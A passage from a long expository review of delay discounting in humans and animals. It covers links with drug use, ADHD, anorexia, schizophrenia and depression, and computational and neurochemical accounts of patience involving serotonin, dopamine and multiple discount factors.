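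The same experiment found no sign that steeper discounting comes before drug use in rats. The patient and impatient rats took equal amounts of cocaine, even when a foot shock accompanied half of their doses. *The mesocorticolimbic system in stimulant use disorder*, a 2025 review, draws the opposite conclusion, based on earlier experiments in which impulsive choice predicted how readily rodents took drugs. Shen and colleagues, who tested only male rats, attribute such conflicts partly to differences between kinds of impulsivity.

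Experiments on rats give the best evidence that a drug itself can change discounting, because the researchers decide which animals receive it. The comparison with people is rough, though, because a hungry rat waiting a minute for food may be using quite different abilities from a person choosing between payments months apart.

### After people stop

If drugs steepen discounting and the change is reversible, it should fade when people stop taking them. In one experiment described in *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, 24 rats could take amphetamine for one hour or six hours a day for 36 days. Discounting became steeper in the six-hour group and shallower in the one-hour group. In the week after the drug stopped, both groups returned to roughly their starting levels. This conflicts with the lasting effects found for cocaine, and the wider evidence on withdrawal is also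 fairly inconsistent.

Comparisons of people who have and haven't quit are hard to interpret. Dali and colleagues cite a study in which dependent smokers discounted more steeply than never-smokers, occasional smokers and former smokers, who did not differ from one another. Quitting might have made the former smokers more patient, or more patient smokers might have found it easier to quit.

Evidence from following smokers over time favours the second explanation. Dali and colleagues describe a study in which smokers' discount rates before they quit predicted whether they started again, and those rates stayed stable. Steep discounting also predicted relapse among people seeking treatment. In IMAGEN, steep discounters who had not smoked in the past month were more likely to resume (hazard ratio 1.59, interval 1.03 to 2.46), but Dali and colleagues don't count this as evidence about relapse,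 because most of these people were occasional smokers who stopped and started.

Steep discounting seems to persist in at least some people after they stop using heroin. One of the three opiate comparisons that MacKillop and colleagues pooled involved 27 abstinent heroin users, who also discounted significantly more steeply than controls. Heroin may have had a lasting effect on them, or the difference may have existed before they used it. We can't tell which from a single measurement after people stop. Measuring the same people before, during and long after heroin use would help distinguish the two, but few people start using heroin, so such a study would need a very large sample.

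### Does lowering discounting reduce drug use?

If steep discounting contributes to drug use, making people more patient should reduce drug use. The most studied method is episodic future thinking, in which people vividly imagine future events. In *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use*, Chen, Wang and Fan (2026) review experiments with people who have substance use problems and conclude that the technique lowers both their discounting and their substance use. They suggest that it works by making people look further ahead and by making future events feel more concrete.

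This supports the view that discounting affects drug use, but less strongly than it seems to. Chen and colleagues describe the studies without pooling their results, so the review gives no average effect. They also say future studies should pay more attention to sample size, diagnosis and participants' other mental disorders. Even a large, careful trial in which both discounting and smoking fell would not show that one fall caused the other. Someone who has just pictured a daughter's wedding in detail may smoke less because the thought is distracting or reminds them why they want to quit, while their answers about money may change for a separate reason.

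A better test would check whether the participants whose discounting fell most also cut their drug use most, and whether the fall in discounting came first. Discount rates from a single test are so noisy that this would take many participants and repeated measurements. Rung and Madden also found that such techniques usually have small effects on discounting, so a trial could fail to reduce drug use simply because it barely changed anyone's patience.

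Contingency management, an established treatment, works without making people more patient. A clinic gives someone trying to quit a small payment or prize each day a test confirms they have not used the drug. Wang and Monterosso report that such payments help more smokers stay abstinent throughout treatment, and that the method also works for other substance use disorders. With a k of 0.02, a payment due tomorrow keeps 98% of its value, while a benefit ten years away keeps just over 1%. Even a small payment can therefore compete with a cigarette, even if better health in old age can't.

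## Is discounting steeper in ADHD and other psychiatric conditions?

Like people with addictions, people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) tend to take the smaller, sooner reward. ADHD is a condition of persistent inattention, hyperactivity or impulsiveness, and *Symptoms of Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* reports that it affects 5.9% of young people and 2.5% of adults. People with depression, schizophrenia and several other diagnoses also tend to discount steeply, while people with anorexia nervosa often discount less than average.

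### How large the difference is in ADHD

*Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder and Monetary Delay Discounting* (Jackson and MacKillop, 2016) pooled 25 comparisons between people with ADHD and controls, with 3,913 participants. People with ADHD discounted more steeply, with an average d of 0.43, compared with 0.61 for clinical addictions. If ln k has a standard deviation of 1.5, the typical person with ADHD has a k about 1.9 times that of the typical control. If money loses half its value in 110 days for the typical control, it does so in about 58 days for the typical person with ADHD. A random person with ADHD discounts more steeply than a random control about 62% of the time.

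The effect was similar for participants under 18 (d = 0.47) and over 18 (d = 0.40), according to *Do ADHD Symptoms, Executive Function, and Study Strategies Predict Temporal Reward Discounting*. It did not depend on whether the money was real or on how many participants also had conduct problems.

All of these tests used money, often imaginary and due in weeks or months. Researchers who study children with ADHD more often use a test with two fixed options, such as one point after 2 seconds or two points after 30 seconds. The child makes the same choice many times and sits through the delay each time. *ADHD and the Choice of Small Immediate Over Larger Delayed Rewards* (Marx, Hacker and colleagues, 2021) examined both kinds of test, using 37 comparisons with 3,763 participants. According to *A critical review of hot executive functioning in youth attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* (Smith,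 Jusko and colleagues, 2023), it found that people with ADHD differed from controls by 0.36 standard deviations on the fixed-option tests and 0.43 on the discounting tests.

Those averages don't show that choices can depend on whether the reward is real. According to Smith and colleagues' reading of the result, young people with ADHD made about half as many impulsive choices on the tests with fixed options when they expected a real reward. Marx and colleagues suggest that imaginary rewards don't motivate people with ADHD, and that this adds to their dislike of delay. Jackson and MacKillop found that real money made no difference, but this doesn't contradict the other findings because it comes from discounting tests, in which people rarely have to sit and wait.

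Small changes to a test can also affect how large the ADHD difference appears. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment with boys aged 8 to 12 in which those with ADHD chose far more impulsively than other boys when they had two options (d = 1.00), but only slightly more when they had five (d = 0.24). In another experiment, 23 children with ADHD discounted money more steeply than 23 controls when they experienced the delays, but not when they imagined them. Groups of 23 are too small to rule out a difference of d = 0.43 for imagined delays.

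*Is waiting for rewards good for you?* (Bado, Salum and colleagues, 2024), the largest recent study, did not find steeper discounting in ADHD. It used data on 1,917 Brazilian children with an average age of 10. Each child chose 15 times between one point after 2 seconds and two points after 20 seconds, and could exchange the points for sweets. The 213 children with ADHD waited on 43% of choices, and the 1,379 children with no disorder waited on 40%. The children with ADHD were therefore about 0.14 standard deviations more patient, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.28. The study was large enough to detect the usual effect, so its result conflicts with the pooled estimate of 0.36.

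Bado and colleagues offer several reasons. Marx and colleagues had found significant publication bias among studies that used tests with fixed options, and many of those studies had 20 or fewer participants per group. Most of them also compared patients recruited from clinics with carefully chosen controls, while two earlier studies of community samples had found no difference. People in poorer countries also tend to discount more steeply, which could narrow the gap between children with and without ADHD.

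The test may also have worked badly in this sample. Children's choices were almost unrelated to their age (r = 0.06) and their IQ (r = 0.03), although both usually correlate with discounting. That makes it doubtful that 15 choices between one point and two points measured patience well. It also weakens Bado and colleagues' other finding, that children's choices did not predict psychiatric disorders three or six years later, or their school performance, alcohol use, body weight or criminal convictions. The evidence still favours a real difference for people diagnosed in clinics, probably somewhat smaller than 0.43. In community samples the difference may be close to zero.

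### A steeper fall in value, or a dislike of waiting

Someone can take the smaller reward because the larger one loses its value quickly over the delay, or because waiting is unpleasant. The psychologist Edmund Sonuga-Barke proposed that both happen in ADHD, as *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the Quick Delay Questionnaire* explains. He calls the dislike of waiting delay aversion, a negative emotional reaction to an imposed delay that people acquire through experience. The two ideas fit in one formula:

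V = A/(1 + kD) − cW

Here D is the delay before the reward arrives, W is the total time the person has to sit and wait, and c is how unpleasant each unit of waiting is. A person with a high k and a c of zero is impatient for rewards but doesn't mind the waiting itself. A person with an ordinary k and a high c will give up part of a reward to escape a boring wait, but may still be patient when choosing between $54 today and $55 in 117 days, because they don't have to sit and wait during the delay.

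To separate the two, researchers have to change W without changing D. *Delay and reward choice in ADHD* did this with 360 young people with ADHD, 349 of their siblings and 112 controls, aged 6 to 17. Participants chose between one point after 2 seconds and two points after 30 seconds. In one condition, taking the single point shortened the trial, so a child could avoid 28 seconds of waiting. In the other, the point came sooner but the trial was no shorter. A child who only wants to escape the wait should prefer the single point only in the first condition, whereas a child with a high k should prefer it in both. Participants with ADHD chose the single point more often than controls in both conditions, and the difference was larger when doing so saved time. Wanting to escape the wait and having a high k therefore both seem to contribute.

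Other evidence is consistent with this. People with ADHD become unusually alert to signs that a delay is coming, much as anxious children do to threats, and a high k alone does not easily explain this. But they also discount imaginary money more steeply, which is hard to explain by a dislike of sitting still unless that dislike has spread to the idea of delay. Difficulty imagining the future may add to the effect. In one study described in the systematic review *ADHD and Moral Development in Childhood and Adolescence*, a stronger preference for immediate rewards was associated with a weaker ability to think about the future.

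An average d may also obscure differences among people with ADHD. Many have difficulties with delay, self-control or timing, but not all three. Some may discount steeply while others discount like people without ADHD.

### What stimulant medication does

Stimulants such as methylphenidate (Ritalin), the standard drug treatment for ADHD, raise dopamine activity in the brain. In *Effects of methylphenidate on discounting of delayed rewards in attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder* (Shiels, Hawk and colleagues, 2009), 49 children with ADHD, aged 9 to 12, took a placebo and two doses of the drug on different days. Neither the children nor the testers knew which the children had taken. The drug reduced discounting when the children experienced the delays and received the money, but it did not change their choices between imaginary rewards.

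The drug may have made waiting easier to bear, which would lower c and leave k unchanged. Or real rewards may give a more sensitive test. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, and a single dose on a test day shows little about the effect of months of treatment. Trials lasting a week or more show that methylphenidate improves attention, inhibition and working memory, but those gains don't necessarily extend to choices about delayed rewards.

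Medication doesn't explain Bado and colleagues' null result. The 106 children with ADHD who had no other disorder and took no medication waited on 45% of choices, again slightly more often than the children with no disorder.

### The pattern across diagnoses

The broadest comparison is a 2019 meta-analysis by Amlung and colleagues, *Delay discounting as a transdiagnostic process in psychiatric disorders*. *The problems with delay discounting* (Bailey, Romeu and Finn, 2021) reports that, in this meta-analysis, people with depression, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia, borderline personality disorder, bulimia nervosa and binge-eating disorder all discounted more steeply than controls. The differences were similar in size, though slightly larger in psychotic disorders. People with anorexia nervosa discounted less steeply than controls.

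Most of the studies behind this pattern compared people who had one disorder with healthy controls. Psychiatric disorders often occur together, so an effect attributed to anxiety in such a study may be due to smoking or depression. *Evaluation of delay discounting as a transdiagnostic research domain criteria indicator* (Levitt, Oshri and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by measuring eight conditions in the same 1,388 Canadian adults, who took the MCQ and filled in screening questionnaires.

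Considered separately, all of the eight conditions except alcohol misuse were associated with steeper discounting: tobacco dependence, cannabis misuse, other drug misuse, depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), anxiety and ADHD. The differences were tiny, accounting for between 0.3% (anxiety and ADHD) and 1.4% (tobacco and depression) of the variation in discounting. For comparison, a d of 0.43 between two groups of equal size corresponds to about 4%.

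Levitt and colleagues then put all eight conditions into one statistical model, which estimates how strongly each is associated with discounting when the others are held constant. Only tobacco, cannabis and depression remained significant. The links with ADHD, anxiety and PTSD did not. This is good evidence that some earlier findings came from overlap between conditions. But the questionnaires screen for symptoms rather than diagnose, and most participants had mild symptoms or none. Discounting could be more strongly linked to ADHD or anxiety among people ill enough to need treatment.

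*Association of temporal discounting with transdiagnostic symptom dimensions* (Keidel, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found similarly small links in 731 American adults tested online. Symptoms of depression, anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder and ADHD, as well as schizotypy (a tendency towards unusual beliefs and experiences), correlated with ln k at between 0.08 and 0.17. At the top of that range, someone one standard deviation above average in symptoms would have a k about a third higher than average. Here too, showing calendar dates instead of numbers of days reduced discounting. It lowered the average k by about 35%, and the change was larger in people who reported more inattention and impulsiveness. The wording of a question therefore mattered about as much as a fairly large difference in symptoms.

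A single number may not describe discounting in everyone with depression. Depression had one of the strongest links to steep discounting in Levitt and colleagues' study, but Brown, Hart and colleagues (2018), in *Impairment in delay discounting in schizophrenia and schizoaffective disorder*, found that 43 people with major depression discounted no differently from 88 healthy controls. Among the depressed patients, those with worse symptoms discounted less. Different symptoms may have opposite effects on discounting. Someone who feels hopeless about the future has little reason to wait for a reward, but someone who no longer enjoys anything may not find an immediate reward tempting. Levitt and colleagues cite one study linking hopelessness to steep discounting and another linking loss of pleasure to shallow discounting. Brown and colleagues also offered at most $10, and they suggest that depressed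 people might discount larger sums more steeply.

### Anorexia nervosa

People with anorexia nervosa eat so little in pursuit of thinness that their weight becomes dangerously low. That looks like an extreme ability to forgo immediate rewards for a distant goal, so researchers have asked whether it extends to money. *Computational Perspectives on Cognition in Anorexia Nervosa* (Radzikowska, Pike and Hall-McMaster, 2025) reviews the studies that fitted a discounting model to patients' choices. The table covers the five comparisons between people with current anorexia and healthy controls.

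| Patients | Average age of patients | Controls | Discounting in patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 25 | 39 | Shallower |
| 36 | 25 | 28 | Shallower |
| 27 | 28 | 75 | Shallower |
| 34 | 16 | 34 | No difference |
| 34 | 15 | 54 | No difference |

Adults with anorexia discounted less than controls, but patients who were mostly adolescents did not differ from controls. This might be because adolescents have usually been ill for less time, but each study had about 34 patients and could easily have missed a moderate difference. In the largest study, the lower discounting came mainly from patients who restrict their food without bingeing or purging.

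After treatment had restored their weight, 43 of that study's patients were tested again and no longer differed from controls. Another study found no difference between 36 people who had been free of symptoms for over a year and 36 controls. *Willing to wait* (Schuman, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites four studies in which discounting returned to normal after weight gain or recovery.

The obvious explanation is that starvation, or something that accompanies it, makes people more patient about money. Hospital treatment could also have changed patients' choices directly, for example by teaching them to relax rules about delaying pleasure. The finding of no difference came from only 43 patients and 31 controls and is compatible with a d of up to about 0.5 in either direction, so discounting may not have returned completely to normal.

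Shallow discounting seems to go with such symptoms outside acute illness too. Schuman and colleagues compared 57 adults who scored high on an eating-attitudes questionnaire with 95 who scored low. The high scorers discounted less and thought more about the future, though none of the participants came from a clinic. The questionnaire also doesn't distinguish anorexia from bulimia, which tends to go with steep discounting. Among the American adults tested online, deliberate restraint in eating also went with slightly lower discount rates (r = −0.08 to −0.11). People who develop anorexia might therefore be somewhat more patient before they become ill, and starvation might add to this. As with heroin, settling the question would require testing a very large sample before anyone becomes ill.

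### The puzzle in schizophrenia

Patients with schizophrenia discount steeply, but Thorpe and colleagues found that the common genetic variants that raise the risk of the illness are associated with slightly shallower discounting (rg = −0.16).

Brown and colleagues measured delay discounting in 51 patients with schizophrenia or the closely related schizoaffective disorder. They excluded about a third of all their participants for inconsistent answers. Among the rest, these patients' average ln k was 1.39 higher than that of healthy controls, a fourfold difference in k. The difference was about as large (1.44) after adjustment for IQ, age, sex, smoking and medication, but the 95% interval for the ratio of k then ranged from about 1.1 to 16. Patients with bipolar disorder also discounted more steeply than controls before adjustment, but the difference was not significant after it.

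If genes for schizophrenia caused this impatience, healthy relatives of patients should show some of it, because they carry many of the same variants. Brown and colleagues cite research that found no abnormality in close relatives and conclude that steep discounting may be part of the illness itself. *Delay discounting and family history of psychopathology in children ages 9–11* (Sloan, Sanches and colleagues, 2023) also found no significant relationship between discounting and a family history of schizophrenia, in a much larger sample of 11,065 American children. A family history of alcohol problems, drug problems, depression, mania or suicidal behavior had no significant relationship with discounting either, once the researchers had controlled for income, education and other circumstances and corrected for testing six conditions. More than half of the children gave erratic answers, but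 the results were similar among those who answered consistently.

Schizophrenia can make people discount more steeply in several ways. It impairs working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and patients who made more errors on a spatial working memory test discounted more steeply. Many patients also lose jobs and income, so they have good reason to take the money now. Antipsychotic drugs act on dopamine and could change discounting too. In one of Brown and colleagues' analyses, patients who took these drugs discounted less steeply, but 88% of the schizophrenia group took them, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the drugs from those of the illness.

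The genetic correlation is also too weak to work against these effects. The part of an observed correlation between two traits that comes from shared common variants is

rg × √(h²₁ × h²₂)

where the two h² are the SNP heritabilities. For discounting, h² is about 0.1. Even if common variants explained all the variation in schizophrenia risk, the result would be −0.16 × √0.1, or about −0.05. An illness that multiplies k several times would easily hide a genetic leaning that small. So the opposite signs are not a contradiction, though why risk variants for schizophrenia should go with patience at all remains unexplained.

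### Is discounting a useful clinical marker?

Bailey and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support describing steep discounting as a behavioral marker of addiction or as a core process behind many disorders, as some researchers have. They point out that discounting correlates at only 0.14 with the severity of addiction, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation in severity. Discounting is also largely unrelated to other measures of impulsivity, so it is unclear what the tests measure.

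A discounting test reveals little about whether a particular person has ADHD. With a d of 0.43, a cut-off halfway between the two group averages would correctly classify about 58% of people with ADHD and 58% of people without it. If the test were given to adults in general, of whom 2.5% have ADHD, only about 3.5% of those who discounted more steeply than the cut-off would have the condition. For alcohol, Bailey and colleagues compare discounting with a ten-question survey about drinking, the Alcohol Use Disorders Identification Test, which typically detects 86% of people with an alcohol use disorder and correctly clears 89% of those without one.

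Steep discounting also can't show which disorder a person has, because it occurs in so many, and much of it may reflect things other than illness. In Brown and colleagues' data, an IQ 15 points higher was associated with a k about 36% lower. *Neural dysfunction during temporal discounting in paediatric Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* found steeper discounting in boys with ADHD than in other boys, but controlling for IQ reduced the difference in k to borderline significance (p = 0.06). Sloan and colleagues report that in one of their earlier analyses, education and household income explained more of the variation in discounting than alcohol use disorder did.

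But controlling for IQ or income, like the genetic subtraction, may remove part of patience itself. It may also remove part of the disorder's effect, since an illness such as schizophrenia can lower both IQ and income.

Defenders of the measure can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that steep discounting, like a high temperature, is worth measuring because it shows that something is wrong and whether treatment is working, even if it doesn't identify the disorder. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, explain how steep discounting could have several causes. A person may discount steeply because waiting is worse for them, for instance if they need the money now, or because they doubt that the later reward will come. Different disorders could raise a person's estimate of either the harm of waiting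 or the risk that the reward won't come. On this view, steep discounting in depression and in ADHD would look the same on the MCQ but need different treatments.

Bailey and colleagues agree that this is possible but object that few researchers have tested it. To work like a patient's temperature, discounting would have to change as patients get better or worse, and give doctors information they can't get by asking about symptoms. Anorexia comes closest to meeting the first requirement, since patients' discounting changed as they regained weight. For ADHD, depression and schizophrenia, most of the evidence comes from testing patients only once.

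## Is patience one setting in the brain, or the result of many?

Story and colleagues argued that steep discounting can have different causes in different psychiatric disorders. Healthy people may also differ for several reasons, and researchers who model choice mathematically have proposed four explanations for a person's k. It could reflect a single adjustable setting in the brain, or an average over many settings that vary between groups of brain cells. It could also reflect poor forecasting of the future, which can make a patient person look impatient, or a sensible response to a world in which promised rewards can vanish and waiting uses up time. If patience depends on one setting, a small change to that setting would affect every choice that involves a delay. The other explanations allow k to differ between people or tasks without any such setting.

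### One adjustable setting

In the most widely used models of reward learning, an agent keeps an estimate V of how much reward to expect from its current situation, and corrects it after every step using the prediction error:

error = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived. Many neuroscientists think that bursts of dopamine signal this error. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* explains that γ in this formula lets the value of a later situation affect the value of the situations that lead to it.

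The neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that the brain sets the parameters of such a learner with chemicals it releases over wide areas. Dopamine would carry the error, and serotonin would set γ. Lowering a person's serotonin should then steepen discounting without changing how fast the person learns or how randomly they choose.

Researchers can lower serotonin for a few hours through diet. The body makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid it gets only from food, so volunteers eat little protein and then drink a mixture of amino acids without tryptophan (*Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*). Schweighofer, Bertin and colleagues (2008), in *Low-Serotonin Levels Increase Delayed Reward Discounting in Humans*, used this method with a task in which people had to keep updating their estimates of delayed rewards. The same people chose the small, quick reward more often and had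 a higher fitted discount rate when their serotonin was low than when it was normal or high. Their learning speed and the randomness of their choices did not change significantly, as Doya's proposal predicts.

The same research group got a different result in a brain scanner. In *Serotonin Differentially Regulates Short- and Long-Term Prediction of Rewards*, Tanaka, Schweighofer and colleagues (2007) tested 12 men on three days, each time after a drink with no tryptophan, a normal amount, or more than four times that amount. The men, who had drunk little water beforehand, chose between 0.8 ml of a sports drink within seconds and 3.2 ml after up to about half a minute. Their choices were the same on all three days, but their brain activity differed.

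Tanaka and colleagues calculated the value of the coming drink with six values of γ, from 0.6 to 0.99 per 2.5-second step, and looked for brain areas whose activity followed each version. These values of γ correspond to effective horizons of about 6 seconds to about 4 minutes. With normal tryptophan, activity in the lower part of the striatum, a deep region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, followed the small-γ versions, and activity in the upper part followed the large-γ versions. Only the short-horizon pattern in the lower part remained without tryptophan, and only the long-horizon pattern in the upper part remained with extra tryptophan.

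Twelve men is a very small sample, and the maps used a statistical threshold that didn't correct for the many places tested. If the result holds, though, serotonin would shift the balance between regions that each have their own γ, rather than set a single γ as Doya proposed.

Experiments on mice have complicated the proposal further. *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations* (Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki, 2021) reviews experiments in which researchers used light to make serotonin neurons fire while a mouse waited for food with its nose in a hole. The mice waited longer, but the effect was largest when food was likely to come and its timing was uncertain, and it depended on where the serotonin went. Stimulating the nerve endings in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, lengthened the wait almost as much as stimulating the neurons themselves.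 Stimulating those in the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum, had no effect in this task, although in another experiment it made animals choose the larger, later reward.

A higher γ should make a mouse wait longer whether or not the timing is uncertain, so Doya and colleagues explain the results differently. In their model, extra serotonin makes the mouse overestimate the chance that food is coming. They now suggest that serotonin signals how much time and how many resources an animal has, and that this signal affects many things, including discounting, risk-taking, exploration and learning speed. They also acknowledge that many findings don't fit.

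*Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (Daw, Kakade and Dayan, 2002) offers an older rival to Doya's proposal. It suggests that the steady level of serotonin signals the average rate of reward over the long run. On the simplest reading, this predicts the opposite of what the mice did. An animal misses more reward by waiting when rewards are plentiful, so more serotonin should make it give up sooner.

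More serotonin also seems to make people wait longer. Lempert, Zaneski and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of dopamine and serotonin on persistence for delayed rewards in humans*, gave 42 young adults escitalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin, and a placebo on different days. On escitalopram, they waited longer for rewards that would arrive at an unknown time. That result appeared after adjusting for anxiety and the order of the sessions, so it needs to be replicated. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that serotonin makes people and animals more willing to wait, but only weak evidence that it does so by setting a single discount factor.

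### Many discount factors at once

Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish proposed in 2009 that the brain contains many small learners, each of which discounts exponentially with its own γ, and that choices reflect all of them together. If the values of γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of a reward t steps away is

∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t)

because the integral of γ^t is γ^(t+1)/(t + 1), which is 1/(t + 1) at γ = 1 and 0 at γ = 0. This is the hyperbolic formula with k = 1 per step, although none of the learners discounts hyperbolically.

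Suppose, for example, that three learners have γ values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. The average value they place on a reward falls by 20% over the first step of delay, mostly because the first learner's value halves. By the eleventh step, the first learner's value is already close to zero, so the average depends almost entirely on the other two and falls by only 3.5%. The rate of discounting therefore falls as the delay grows, as it does in people.

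Other values of k require an uneven spread of γ across learners. If the share of learners with a given γ is proportional to γ^(1/k − 1), the average becomes 1/(1 + kt). With a lower k, more learners have a γ close to 1. On this account, two people with different discount rates have different mixtures of fast and slow learners.

A mixture of many learners is robust to losing a few of them only over short delays. Over long delays, its patience depends almost entirely on the few learners that discount most slowly. If the even spread loses its slowest-discounting tenth, the learners with γ above 0.9, the value of a reward t steps away falls to 0.9^t times what it was. One step ahead, the value falls only from 0.50 to 0.45. Thirty steps ahead, 4% of the old value is left.

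The gradient that Tanaka and colleagues saw in the striatum fits this account. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* (2025), a theoretical paper, also points to cells in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, regions involved in memory, that seem to play a similar role. Neither shows that a person's k comes from such a mixture. To show this, researchers would have to estimate the spread of time scales in each person's brain and check whether it predicts their choices.

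The hyperbolic shape of discounting is weak evidence about whether patience is one setting or many, because averaging almost any set of exponentials gives a curve whose discount rate falls with delay. If each person in a group discounted exponentially but at a different rate, a single curve fitted to all their choices would look roughly hyperbolic.

### Imperfect foresight

Some people who seem impatient may care about the future as much as the present but be unable to predict it accurately. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) works out how a perfectly patient person with noisy forecasts would behave.

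Suppose an event t months away has a true value u that the person doesn't know. The person imagines it and gets an estimate s, which is right on average but contains random error. The error's variance grows in proportion to the delay, so it is σ_ε² × t. The person also knows from experience that events of this kind are worth μ on average, with a variance of σ_u². The best possible forecast combines the two:

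forecast = μ + D(t) × (s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + (σ_ε²/σ_u²) × t)

The further off an event is, the less the person relies on their estimate and the more they rely on the average. If that average is zero, the typical forecast is D(t) × u, and the person behaves exactly like a hyperbolic discounter whose k is σ_ε²/σ_u², the noise added per month divided by the real variation between events.

If that ratio is 0.1 and the average holiday is worth 10, then from ten months away a holiday worth 20 looks worth 15, and a dull one worth 4 looks worth 7. This is one way to tell bad forecasting from impatience, since an impatient person would value the dull holiday at less than 4.

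Gabaix and Laibson also predict that people discount less when they are more intelligent, know the kind of choice well or have more time to think. People with higher IQs do tend to have a lower k, and vividly imagining future events makes people more patient. In a model by Gershman and Bhui, which the Oregon paper describes, people think harder about larger rewards, so their forecasts are less noisy. This would explain why people discount large sums less steeply than small ones.

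In an abstract computer task, monkeys behaved as if a reward lost 10% of its value with each second of delay. In another computer task with the same timing but set up like foraging, the same monkeys hardly discounted at all. A fixed discount factor can't produce both results. The monkeys probably didn't understand the first task, as Blanchard and Hayden, who ran the experiment, concluded.

The account has more trouble with the MCQ. A question that offers "$55 in 117 days" states the amount and the date, so there is little to forecast except whether the money will arrive and how useful it will be. The account also predicts that nobody would want to restrict their own future choices, because it attributes changes of mind to better information rather than lapses of self-control. But some people with addictions do seem to struggle against what they will want later, like those who vow every morning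 to stop. Gabaix and Laibson say their mechanism exists alongside ordinary impatience, so a person's k could reflect both.

### A response to the environment

An animal that buries food for the winter may dig it up and eat it at once if it notices a thief nearby, which looks impatient but makes sense. In 1998 Peter Sozou asked what discounting would look like if it reflected this kind of risk, and *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* describes his argument.

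If a reward has the same chance of disappearing on each day, its probability of surviving a delay D is e^(−λD), where λ (lambda) is the hazard rate. An animal that knows λ should therefore discount exponentially. Usually it doesn't know λ. Suppose it considers low rates more likely than high ones, with a probability density of (1/k) × e^(−λ/k), which has an average of k. Averaging over all possible rates gives

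∫₀^∞ (1/k) × e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λD) dλ = 1/(1 + kD)

An animal that is uncertain about a reward's hazard rate, the daily chance of losing the reward, should discount hyperbolically. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. The expected rate for the first day is about 10%. If the reward is still there after a month, the higher rate is almost ruled out, and the expected rate has dropped to about 1%.

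Mathematically this is the same average that Kurth-Nelson and Redish take, with γ = e^(−λ), but they place the variety in the brain's learners, while Sozou places it in the animal's beliefs about the world. On his account, people who have seen promises broken should discount more steeply, even if their brains are otherwise the same as everyone else's. The Boston tax filers didn't become less patient when their income fell for a year, but beliefs about how reliably people keep their promises might take decades to form.

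Waiting also uses time that an animal could spend on something else. Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, derive how an animal should value a delayed reward if it wants as much reward per minute as possible. Say that taking a reward r involves a wait of T seconds, and that the animal then spends T_out seconds on other things before the same choice comes round again. If it earns nothing in that time, an immediate reward v is equally good when it gives the same rate:

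v/T_out = r/(T + T_out), so v = r/(1 + T/T_out)

This is a hyperbola with discount rate k = 1/T_out. Four pellets after 30 seconds are worth 2.7 pellets now to a rat that spends 60 seconds between choices, and 1.3 pellets to a rat that spends 15. The discount rate comes entirely from the experiment's timing, without any built-in impatience in the rat.

If the animal gets rewards between choices, it misses some of them by waiting. For a given delay, this loss is the same whether the delayed reward is large or small, so it is a bigger share of a small reward. This is another explanation for why large rewards lose proportionally less value with delay.

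Real animals are more impatient than this. They accept or refuse single offers almost optimally, but when they choose between two rewards they take the quick one too often. Sutlief and colleagues think the animals underestimate the time they spend between choices. If the rat with 60 seconds between choices behaved as though it had 15, it would take two pellets now over four in 30 seconds, and would earn 2 pellets a minute instead of 2.7.

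Sutlief and colleagues' argument applies poorly to payments sent by post. A person who chooses $55 in 117 days can work, sleep and earn as usual in the meantime, so the wait takes no time away from other activities. The argument could still explain MCQ answers if people apply habits from waiting in person to these payments, but nobody has shown that they do.

### What dopamine drugs do

If dopamine set the discount rate, drugs that raise dopamine's effects and drugs that block them should push choices in opposite directions. Castrellon, Meade and colleagues (2020) pooled 117 effects from about 1,549 rats to test this in *Dopaminergic modulation of reward discounting in healthy rats*. Dopamine acts on two families of receptor, D1-like and D2-like, and a transporter clears it away. Drugs such as methylphenidate and amphetamine act on the transporter and leave more dopamine in place. In the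 table, a positive d means steeper discounting on the drug than on a placebo.

| Drug | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks D1-like receptors | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.77 |
| Blocks D2-like receptors | 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.70 |
| Activates D1-like receptors | 0.14 | −0.10 to 0.37 |
| Activates D2-like receptors | 0.04 | −0.25 to 0.34 |
| Acts on the transporter | −0.34 | −0.65 to −0.03 |

Blocking dopamine made rats discount more steeply, and leaving more of it in place made them discount less. Both results fit the idea, but it doesn't explain why activating the dopamine receptors directly had no reliable effect.

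The results are also less certain than the table suggests. There were signs of publication bias for both types of blocker, so their true effects are probably smaller. The transporter result changed when Castrellon and colleagues left out any one of nine effects. It was more robust (d = −0.41) when they excluded drugs that act more on noradrenaline, a related chemical. But Long-Evans rats, a common laboratory strain, showed no reduction.

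Depending on the study, the pooled rats also chose between a small reward and a bigger one that was delayed, uncertain or took more effort to get. Castrellon and colleagues found no sign that the drugs affected these three kinds of choice differently, though they may have had too few studies to detect a difference. A drug that altered a discount factor should affect only choices about delay. A drug that made rats less willing to put up with any drawback for a bigger reward would affect all three, and the blockers look more like this second kind of drug.

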